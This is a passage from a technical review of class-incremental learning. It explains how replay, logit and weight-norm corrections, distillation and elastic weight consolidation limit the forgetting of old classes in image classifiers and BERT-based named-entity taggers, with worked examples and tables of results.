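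In the Few-NERD test described earlier, where full labels gave a final F1 of 66.3, iCaRL reached 42.3 with five stored words per class. Ma and colleagues' method reached 51.2 with the same number of stored words. Their method also finds and relabels names belonging to old classes in the new text and trains the features differently, so its gain over iCaRL doesn't come from replay alone.

### The imbalance that remains

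With a fixed store, the old classes fall further behind at every round. In Wu and colleagues' setting, each new class has 500 images, and the numbers develop as follows:

| Old classes | Stored images per old class | New images for each old one | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 50 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 33 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 80 | 25 | 20 | 3.0 |

The last column estimates how far the imbalance shifts the logits. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax*, derive it from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of class $y$ for an input $x$ is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$. The first factor is how likely the class is to produce such an input, and the second is the share of the class in the training data. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a network that has learned these probabilities has logits of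 the form

$$z_y = \ln P(x \mid y) + \ln P(y) + \text{constant}.$$

When the new class has 20 times as many examples as the old one, its logit has an advantage of ln 20 ≈ 3.0 on every input. An image that is equally likely under both classes gets a probability of 0.95 for the new class and 0.05 for the old one. The network predicts the old class only if the image is more than 20 times as likely under the old class as under the new one.

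Measured errors also favour the new classes. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, tested a network trained with replay after it had learned the last of five groups of 20 classes. Of 8,000 test images from old classes, the network assigned 4,027 to a new class and 1,333 to the wrong old class. It misclassified only 314 of the 2,000 images from new classes. When Huang and colleagues added ten groups of classes and trained on each new image once, a network with replay assigned 38 per cent of the test images to the newest group, although only 10 per cent belonged to it.

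The offset is only an estimate. Twenty-five images represent a class less well than 500 do, and Wu and colleagues argue that the stored images occupy too narrow a region of the feature space. This also favours the new classes, but the number of examples doesn't reflect it.

The calculation is slightly different for a tagger, because its classes are not equally common in the text it will read. Suppose the stored and new sentences together contain 8,000 location words and 400 person words, which is again 20 to 1. The CoNLL text has about 0.75 location words for each person word, so locations are 27 times too common relative to persons, and the offset is ln 27 = 3.3. If locations and O occur in their usual proportions, the person logit should be raised by 3.3. Lowering the location logit instead would make the tagger label many locations as O. Using the old tagger to fill in the missing person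 labels in the new text reduces the imbalance in the training data.

### Correcting the scores by the class counts

The offset comes from the class shares, so the most direct correction is to divide each predicted probability by its class's share of the training data. *A Comparative Study of Calibration Methods for Imbalanced Class Incremental Learning* (Aggarwal, Popescu and colleagues, 2022) compared this with other corrections on three image collections whose classes also differed in size. Dividing by class share improved accuracy the most but made the probabilities less trustworthy, which matters if a program uses the tagger's confidence to decide which names a person should check.

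Huang and colleagues apply the correction during training. They add the logarithm of each class's share of recent batches to its logit before computing the softmax, and omit this term at test time. The term accounts for the imbalance, so the weights don't have to. On CIFAR-10, this improved on the best earlier method by 4.6 per cent, with almost no extra computation.

### Retraining on equal numbers

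Castro et al. remove the imbalance by training a second time on a balanced set. They first train the whole network on all the new and stored images for 40 passes. Then they cut each new class to the number of images stored for an old class and train for 30 more passes, starting at a tenth of the original learning rate. In Wu and colleagues' last round, that would leave 25 images for each of the 100 classes and discard 95 per cent of the new images. Training on so few new images could make the network forget the new classes, so Castro et al. add a temporary distillation loss in the second stage.

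When 100 classes arrived two at a time, this method averaged 63.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.1 for iCaRL. When they arrived 50 at a time, it averaged 60.8 and iCaRL 61.8. Castro et al. also used more varied copies of the training images, so the balanced stage accounts for only part of the difference.

A faster version freezes the lower layers and retrains only the output layer on the balanced set. For a tagger, this takes minutes. It can neither damage nor repair the features, and a few examples per class may not be enough to fit the hundreds of output weights each class has.

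### A correction with two parameters

Wu and colleagues reduce the number of weights to fit to two. Their method has four steps:

1. Set aside a tenth of the stored images, and an equal number per class of the new ones.
2. Train the whole network on the remaining images, with distillation.
3. Freeze every layer, replace each new-class logit $z$ with $az + b$, and fit $a$ and $b$ on the images set aside.
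4. Use the corrected logits for all predictions, with the old-class logits unchanged.

With $a = 1$ and $b = -3.0$, the correction would cancel an offset of ln 20. The factor $a$ can also correct new logits that are too spread out. All the new classes share the two numbers, so two or three images per old class are enough to estimate them.

With the 100 classes split into five groups, the correction raised final accuracy from 40.3 to 56.7 per cent. Retraining the output layer, in the diagnostic test described earlier, raised it to 60.9 per cent, so the two-parameter correction achieved about four fifths of the gain from retraining.

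The gains were larger with more classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of photographs in ten groups and 20,000 stored images, Wu and colleagues' method finished at 73.2 per cent and that of Castro et al. at about 52, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. The gain averaged 11.1 points over the ten rounds. On a face-recognition task with 10,000 people, added 1,000 at a time, Wu and colleagues' method finished at 88.0 per cent and iCaRL at 65.6, with an average gain of 13.2 points. On the small images, their method did slightly worse than that of Castro et al. when classes arrived five or ten at a time.

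Setting images aside leaves the network with fewer old images to learn features from. Reserving 40 per cent of the stored images instead of 10 per cent lowered the final accuracy on the 100 classes from 56.7 to 51.2 per cent.

### Rescaling the new rows

Zhao and colleagues found that the rows of the newest classes were much longer than those of the old ones, although all the rows had been about equally long after the first round. Their method, weight aligning, needs no reserved images. After ordinary training, it multiplies every new row by

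$$\gamma = \frac{\text{average length of the old rows}}{\text{average length of the new rows}}.$$

If the old rows have an average length of 2 and the new rows 3, $\gamma$ is 0.67, and a logit of 6 for a new class becomes 4. All the new rows shrink by the same factor, so their relative lengths stay the same.

*Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* tested weight aligning on 100 classes learned in five groups. The method raised final accuracy from 43.3 to 50.8 per cent with replay alone, and from 42.9 to 59.2 per cent with replay and distillation together. Joint training reached 70.1 per cent. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, weight aligning reached a final accuracy of 81.1 per cent, compared with 73.2 per cent for Wu and colleagues' method, but on a subset of 100 classes the two methods were level.

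Rescaling corrects the bias only to the extent that row length causes it, and the text classifiers of Zheng, Qiu and Ma forgot their old classes even though the new rows were no longer than the old ones. Rescaling can also go wrong with negative logits, since multiplying −3 by 0.67 gives −2, which raises the score. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by keeping the output weights positive during training, which works because their network's features are never negative. BERT's features can be negative, so positive weights would not guarantee non-negative logits in a tagger built on it.

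*Continual Learning in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2021) describes a variant that uses class counts instead of row lengths. It divides the largest class's count by each class's count, raises the ratio to a power, and multiplies that class's row by the result. With an exponent of 0.2, a class with a twentieth as many examples as the largest class has its row multiplied by 1.8.

### Old classes that suffer more than others

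These corrections treat the old classes as one group, but a network can forget some of them far more than others, even when the store holds equal numbers of each. Tamajo and colleagues sampled 1,200 updates of image networks. Each update added 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the classes in a collection, and the store kept 8, 20 or 40 per cent of the images of every old class. They measured forgetting as the share of original accuracy that each class lost. On average, the gap between the most and the least forgotten class was 55 to 71 percentage points, depending on the collection and the round. The gap between the more forgotten half of the classes and the other half was 25 to 28 points.

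To find out why, they compared the output-layer gradient from a class's stored images with the gradient its full original data would have given, throughout each update. The more the difference worked against the class, the more the network forgot it. The rank correlation between this measure and forgetting, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes.

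Tamajo and colleagues also repeated some updates, changing only the new classes. The stored images of an old class tended to represent it worse when the new classes pushed harder against its row, so a sample that is good enough for one update may be too small for another. They note that predicting the forgetting does not prove what caused it.

One suggestion is to store more examples of the classes most at risk of being forgotten, but that risk depends on the new classes, which aren't yet known when the examples are stored. Text takes up so little space that a tagger's store can hold more examples than one update needs, so the choice of which to replay can wait until the new classes are known. If the old tagger often labels the new place names as organisations, the update should replay extra sentences that contain organisations.

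### The order in which examples arrive

Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, show that two old classes with equal numbers of examples can still fare differently because of when the network saw them. The push that each example gives a class's logit, up or down, fades as training goes on. They summarise the history of class $k$ after $N$ examples as

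$$Q_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \lambda^{N-n}\, s_k[n],$$

where $s_k[n]$ is +1 if example $n$ belongs to the class and −1 if not, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the past fades. Take four examples and $\lambda = 0.5$. If the class's only example came first, $Q$ is −0.81, and if it came last, $Q$ is 0.06. Ma and Zhu prove that, of two classes with equally many examples, the one whose examples came earlier never ends with the higher value. In their experiments, the networks predicted early classes rarely but usually correctly, so precision was high and recall low.

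Their remedy changes the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y} + c \sum_{k \neq y} \left(Q_k / Q_{\max}\right)^r e^{z_k}}.$$

Here $Q_k$ is updated with a modified rule that keeps it from falling below zero, and $Q_{\max}$ is its upper limit. A class with few recent examples has a small $Q_k$, so examples of other classes push its logit down less. The exponent $r$ sets how much this push is reduced. The constant $c$ makes the formula equal to ordinary cross-entropy when the classes are balanced and evenly mixed over time.

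Ma and Zhu added this loss to five existing methods and tested them on three image collections, with 20 stored images per class. Final accuracy rose in every case, by 0.9 to 8.4 points, and training took about 0.8 per cent longer. In a test with plain replay and 2,000 stored images, the best settings raised final accuracy from 42.4 to 47.6 per cent. But with $r = 5$, the strongest protection they tried, accuracy fell below 39 per cent because the loss held the new classes back too much. They also assume that the influence of past training fades at a fixed rate, which may not be true of real networks.

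In the running example, the tagger learned its three old types together, so the order of learning can't have favoured one of them. Order begins to matter at the next extension, when the tagger will have gone longer without new examples of persons than of locations.

### Privacy, storage and memorising

The main objection to replay is that the old data may be unavailable. Aggarwal and colleagues mention medical privacy, data that has disappeared from the web, and devices with little memory as reasons. Rebuffi and colleagues leave as an open problem the case where no raw examples can be stored because of privacy.

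Privacy is the hardest of these to answer, but replay can use other correctly labelled examples of the old classes instead of the originals. For instance, annotators can label the old types in a few hundred sentences of public news. The new text should resemble the original data, since mentions of people in transcribed speech, for example, are poor substitutes for mentions of people in news.

Storing old images takes significant memory. The title of *A Model or 603 Exemplars* refers to the choice between storing an extra copy of a small network and storing 603 small images, which take the same amount of memory. Storage hardly matters for a tagger, because the whole CoNLL training text takes about one megabyte, while the weights of the standard BERT model take around 400 megabytes.

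With a small store, the network is also more likely to overfit, memorising the stored examples and still forgetting the rest of the class. Huang and colleagues warn that methods that train only on the store run this risk and also waste most of the new data. Castro et al. reduce the risk by making eleven more versions of every image, with varied brightness, contrast, cropping and orientation. The equivalent for a tagger is to replace the names in stored sentences with others of the same type. Tracking the score on old-class sentences kept out of the store is enough to detect overfitting.

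A second network can learn to generate examples of the old classes for the classifier to train on, so no old data has to be stored. Wu and colleagues object that such methods struggle with complex objects and scenes, and Zhao and colleagues add that they require training an extra network and depend heavily on its quality. Current language models write fluent news sentences, so the objection about quality is weaker for a tagger. Someone still has to check the labels, and the sentences probably contain a narrower range of names and contexts than real news. A generator trained on private text may also reproduce names from it, which brings the privacy problem back.

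## Distillation and penalties on weight change

Two methods use the old network to limit forgetting without replaying old data, so they can be used even when nobody can store or label old examples. Distillation trains the extended network to reproduce the old network's outputs for the old classes. A weight penalty discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for those classes.

### Matching the old network's outputs

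In distillation, the old network is called the teacher and the extended one the student. The teacher scores every input in the new data, and the student trains on the new labels and on the teacher's scores together. *Learning without Forgetting* defines the second loss as

$$L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{e^{u_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

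where $u_k$ is the teacher's logit for class $k$, $z_k$ is the student's, and the sums run over the old classes only. The total loss is $L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}}$. A larger $\lambda$ favours the old classes, and Li and Hoiem mostly used 1.

Suppose a tagger has three old labels (person, organisation and O), and earlier steps on the new text have already damaged it. For "Ekeus", the student's person logit has fallen from 3 to 2 and its O logit has risen from 1 to 2. With $T = 1$, the numbers are:

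| Old label | Teacher's logit | Teacher's probability | Student's logit | Student's probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 0.787 | 2 | 0.422 | −0.365 |
| Organisation | 1 | 0.107 | 1 | 0.155 | +0.049 |
| O | 1 | 0.107 | 2 | 0.422 | +0.316 |

The gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. This is the usual softmax gradient, with the teacher's probabilities as targets instead of zeros and ones. The next gradient step therefore raises the person logit and lowers the other two. The loss is 0.97, and its minimum is 0.67, reached when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

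The temperature $T$ flattens both distributions. With $T = 2$, the teacher's probabilities become 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so its scores for unlikely classes affect the loss more. Li and Hoiem chose $T = 2$ after a search, but found that other reasonable losses did nearly as well.

### Supplying the missing old labels

Distillation suits taggers because the teacher can fill in the labels that the new text lacks. Monaikul, Castellucci and colleagues (2021) built two taggers on this idea in *Continual Learning for Named Entity Recognition*.

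ExtendNER has one output layer, enlarged as described earlier, and a loss that depends on each word's label. If a word has a new label, such as location, the tagger trains on that label with cross-entropy. If the label is O, the tagger trains to match the teacher's output instead. Because "Baghdad" is labeled as a location, the teacher's mistaken O for it is not used in the loss.

The teacher has no output for locations. *A Neural Span-Based Continual Named Entity Recognition Model* (Zhang and Chen, 2023) notes that ExtendNER therefore gives the new labels small constant targets. Suppose the person's name "Ekeus" is labelled O, and the student still has its original logits and a location logit of 0. Training on the label O would give a gradient of +0.76 on the person logit and −0.90 on the O logit. Training on the teacher's probabilities, with a target near zero for location, gives a gradient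 of −0.03 on the person logit and +0.04 on the location logit. The false label no longer harms the person row, and training on this word teaches the location row to produce a low logit for a person's name.

AddNER keeps the old output layer and adds a separate one for each round, with its own O tag. Training uses every word for both layers, teaching the old one to match the teacher and the new one to match the labels. For "Baghdad", the teacher's O means only "no old type", so it doesn't contradict the location label. If the layers conflict at prediction time because several predict the start of a name, AddNER uses the prediction with the highest probability.

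Monaikul and colleagues split the CoNLL text into four parts, labelled one entity type in each, and trained a BERT tagger on the parts in turn. They did the same with six types from OntoNotes, and averaged the results over several orders of the types. On CoNLL, they first tested two versions without distillation, both with the old output layer frozen. When BERT was not frozen, F1 on the first type fell from 83.8 to 35.0 after training on a second type, and the overall score was 56.2. When BERT was frozen as well, the overall score was 57.5, this time because the tagger learned the new type badly.

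With distillation, F1 on the first OntoNotes entity type was 78.0 at the start and 77.9 after five more types were added. ExtendNER scored only 0.24 points lower on CoNLL and 0.78 lower on OntoNotes than a tagger that kept training on text with all the labels. Treating the teacher's most likely label as certain scored 0.37 and 0.81 points lower than using its probabilities. AddNER and ExtendNER scored about the same.

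### Where distillation fails

Distillation on new inputs penalizes a change only if it alters the student's probabilities over the old classes on those inputs. In the two-feature example, every new input has the features (1, 1), and the teacher scores it 3 for A and 3 for B, which gives each a probability of 0.5. Training on C pushes the two old rows down equally, so the student's probabilities over A and B also stay at 0.5 each. The distillation gradient is therefore zero at every step, and the network still forgets both old classes at the fourth step. An input of class A would have revealed the forgetting, but the new data contain none.

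Li and Hoiem warn that the new task's images may be a poor sample of the old task's inputs. Distillation still worked well in their experiments, where the old and new tasks had separate outputs.

The choice of training sentences also matters for taggers. Zhang and Chen compared random parts of OntoNotes with sentences chosen because they contain the new type. In the chosen text, names of old types appear only when they share a sentence with one of the new type, and every sentence contains a name. After six types, ExtendNER was 4.2 points behind joint training with random text and 12.0 behind with chosen text. AddNER's gap grew from 4.2 to 6.1. Joint training also scored lower on the chosen text, so these gaps already account for that text being poorer training material.

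The other weakness is that the student copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher misses a person's name, the student learns to miss it too, and then becomes the teacher for the next round. The teacher's probabilities at least show how uncertain it is. A more direct remedy is to discard doubtful predictions, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2023 by filtering the old tagger's labels by entropy. In one of their examples, the old tagger marked the word "cooperation" as part of a language's name, and the filter removed that label. They acknowledge that some wrong labels get through.

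Their results also show that distillation doesn't cancel the effect of false labels left in the loss. When entity types were added one at a time, the full method scored 74.2 on I2B2 and 66.7 on OntoNotes 5. With distillation but without the filled-in labels, it scored 54.9 and 59.4.

*GenCNER* applies the same idea to a tagger that outputs a list of names, each with a first word, a last word and a type. It scores each name by the least certain of these three parts and drops names that score below a threshold set for each type. The threshold never exceeds the median score for that type, so at least half of the teacher's names of every type remain.

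Mistakes do not always build up over successive rounds. Zhang and Chen describe a sentence in which AddNER missed "Texas" just after learning countries, cities and states, but found it later. They suggest that repeated distillation can smooth out errors in the original labels.

### Scoring phrases, and a comparison from 2026

SpanKL, Zhang and Chen's own method, has no O label and decides separately for each type whether a phrase is a name of that type. For a phrase from word $i$ to word $j$, the score for type $k$ is

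$$z_k(i,j) = \frac{a_k(h_i)\cdot b_k(h_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the features of the first and last words, $a_k$ and $b_k$ are small trainable layers belonging to that type, and $d$ is the length of the vectors they produce. A sigmoid turns the score into a probability. Each new type gets its own two layers.

The new labels train the scores for the new types, and the teacher's probabilities train the scores for the old types. The old data labelled "Baghdad" only as "not a person" and "not an organisation", so adding a location type doesn't require the model to unlearn anything.

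Zhang, Fan and colleagues (July 2026) compared methods including these and their own, FSE, which adds a component, shared by all types, that rules out unlikely phrases. The taggers learned six types one at a time on OntoNotes and 66 types in eight groups on Few-NERD. The table gives the final F1 over all types for OntoNotes and over the eight groups for Few-NERD.

| Method | OntoNotes | Few-NERD |
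|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential fine-tuning | 23.6 | 7.2 |
| ExtendNER | 85.0 | 56.2 |
| ExtendNER with generated old examples (L&R) | 84.4 | 57.0 |
| AddNER | 85.0 | 59.3 |
| SpanKL | 89.0 | 62.2 |
| FSE | 89.2 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 67.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned, asked for all types at once | 14.7 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned, asked for each group separately | 74.6 | 35.6 |
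| Joint training of FSE | 90.1 | 66.8 |

Distillation accounts for most of the gap between the first and last rows. The choice among the better methods matters much less, and removing FSE's shared component lowered its score by only 0.5 points on OntoNotes and 0.7 on Few-NERD. The table may understate FSE's advantage, because the scores for AddNER, ExtendNER and SpanKL match those in Zhang and Chen's 2023 paper, which used a larger version of BERT than FSE does.

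The language models had a different disadvantage. GPT-5 received only the names of the types, which may not convey what the annotators meant by them. Newer models may also do better. Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, was trained on the same sequence of parts as the taggers, but its training instructions named one group of types at a time, so its training included no requests for all the types at once. Asking about each group separately helped a lot, but the model still forgot much more than the small taggers trained with distillation.

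### Reading DNA and RNA with modified letters

Distillation also works with networks that use the CTC loss, such as the RNA readers described earlier. IL-AD, a 2024 method for reading DNA and RNA that contain modified letters, adds a distillation term to the sequence loss. Such a term can compare the symbol probabilities of the old and new networks at every time step.

An old network with outputs for only the four standard bases will probably read m6A as A. At those time steps, distillation pulls the new network back towards A while the CTC loss pushes it towards the new symbol. ExtendNER avoids this conflict by leaving out the teacher wherever a word has a new label, but CTC labels have no fixed position. One solution is to apply distillation only to molecules known to be unmodified.

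### Elastic weight consolidation

Weight penalties protect the old network's weights instead of its outputs. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *NERDA-Con* (2022) applied to name taggers. Its loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old training and $F_i$ is its importance. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important weights.

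Cossu, Carta and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the usual estimate of importance:

$$F_i = \text{average over the old data of } \left(\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

A weight is important if small changes to it strongly affect the probability of the correct class. Calculating importance requires the old training data once, at the end of the old training, so someone who has only the finished tagger can't do it. A related method, memory aware synapses, measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the outputs. This needs no labels, so a programmer could run it on any text similar to the old training data.

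In the two-feature example with frozen features, the old network gives an input of class A a probability of 0.953 for A, so the gradient of the log-probability for A's first weight is 0.047. For an input of class B, the gradient is zero because the first feature is zero. With equal numbers of both classes, the average squared gradient, which is the weight's importance $F$, is 0.0011. The other three old weights have the same importance. These values are tiny because the network already gives the correct class a high probability, so $\lambda$ has to be large. With $\lambda = 400$, the penalty has a stiffness of $\lambda F = 0.45$.

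At the first step the weights are still at their old values, so the penalty's gradient is zero and A's first weight falls from 3 to 2.512, as before. At the second step, the gradient from the new data is 0.341 and the gradient from the penalty is 0.45 × (2.512 − 3) = −0.219. Their sum is 0.122, so the weight falls to 2.390, instead of 2.171 without the penalty. After that, the penalty's gradient outweighs the new data's, and the weight rises back towards 3.

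The network still loses class A. C's row didn't exist during the old training, so the penalty gives it no importance and it can grow freely. At the ninth step, an input of class A scores 2.86 for A and 2.88 for C. The penalty has delayed the forgetting from the fourth step to the ninth. A larger $\lambda$ can't prevent it, because in the limit the old rows are frozen, and the earlier table shows that the network with frozen old rows loses class A at the seventh step.

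If the system were told that the input belongs to A or B, it would compare 2.86 with −0.14 and answer correctly. A weight penalty can therefore work when the task is known at test time, because it keeps the old rows and the lower layers close to a state in which they could tell the old classes apart, which is enough in that case. A tagger with one output layer must also choose between old and new classes, and the penalty does not train that comparison.

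### Replay against penalties and distillation

Cossu and colleagues tested these methods on recurrent networks, the kind Chen and Moschitti used. Each network read a whole sequence before giving it one label. Training introduced the classes two at a time, over five rounds for handwritten digits read row by row, and over ten rounds each for spoken words and hand-drawn sketches. All the classes shared one output layer. The table gives the average accuracy over all classes after the last round, in per cent.

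| Method | Digits | Spoken words | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| EWC | 21 | 10 | 12 |
| Memory aware synapses | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Distillation | 31 | 12 | 12 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 93 | 53 | 47 |
| Replay | 89 | 73 | 49 |
| Joint training | 97 | 89 | 96 |

The penalties did no better than training with no protection against forgetting, which leaves the network able to recognise only the last pair of classes. Replay and gradient episodic memory did far better. Both store old examples, and gradient episodic memory adjusts each update so that it doesn't conflict with them. On the sketches, though, both reached only about half the accuracy of joint training.

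Distillation did little better than the penalties, though it reached 70 per cent on the digits in an ordinary network that read each image all at once. Cossu and colleagues found it the hardest method to tune. Their new data contained no examples of the old classes, which is the worst case for distillation. ExtendNER did much better, probably because its new text contained many names of the old types for the teacher to label, and the student could compare these with the labelled words of the new type.

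A further test used the same ten digits in every round but scrambled the pixels differently each time. It added no new classes that could outscore the old ones, and EWC raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 31 to 92 per cent, matching replay. EWC didn't help the recurrent network even on this task, where accuracy was 58 per cent with EWC and 61 per cent with no protection. Feeding in the same images as longer sequences reduced every method's accuracy, but replay's fell less than that of the penalties and distillation. A long sequence applies the same weights many times, which may make small changes to them more damaging.

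When Cossu and colleagues gave each pair of classes its own outputs and told the network which pair to use, even the unprotected network kept most of what it had learned. In a tagger with one output layer, adding a penalty to distillation could help by limiting representation drift, but it can't replace labels for the old names.

### Keeping old classes by learning little

A method can also look good because it barely changes the network. Kim and Han make this criticism of methods for adding image classes, most of which combine distillation with stored examples. In their test with a retrained output layer, described earlier, the scores of five such methods stayed nearly flat and ended at 62.6 to 63.5 per cent, compared with 70.8 per cent for joint training.

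One of the five, AFC, resembles a weight penalty. It estimates how much the loss depends on each part of the features and limits how far the important parts can change. It scored 62.9 per cent with a retrained output layer both before and after the five rounds.

Kim and Han froze the lower layers after the first 500 classes to show how little the methods gained from their updates. They trained each new group's rows separately, in a cosine output layer with a softmax over that group only, and combined the rows at the end. This took about 10 passes over each group's data instead of the usual 90 to 120, and no stored images. The final accuracy was 60.5 per cent, compared with 59.0 for AFC and 41.0 for LUCIR, another of the five.

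Only DER, which adds a feature extractor for every group, did better, at 63.8 per cent. Kim and Han then let the extractors share their lower layers and added only a new top block for each group. This raised the final accuracy to 64.7 per cent and cut the computation for each prediction by up to 65 per cent. They leave open whether a network of fixed size could do as well.

The criticism also applies to distillation in taggers. Zhang and colleagues argue that strictly matching the old tagger's output probabilities makes the new one too rigid, so they loosen the match. Their method compares attention weights, which set how much each word draws on each other word. BERT computes several sets of these weights, called heads, in each layer. A strict loss compares every weight in the old and new taggers. Their version compares sums over the heads or over the words, so individual weights can change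 if the totals stay similar.

On I2B2, the tagger scored 68.7 without this loss, 71.5 with the strict version and 74.2 with the looser one. A version that kept only one total per head scored 70.2, so the match can also be too loose. The order was the same on OntoNotes 5.

Comparing such taggers with joint training is another way to check whether they keep learning. In the 2026 comparison, FSE finished 0.8 points below joint training on OntoNotes, a much smaller gap than Kim and Han's image networks had. BERT's pretraining had probably already supplied most of the features the new types needed. On Few-NERD, which has many more types, the gap grew from 1.1 points after the second group to 3.1 after the eighth.
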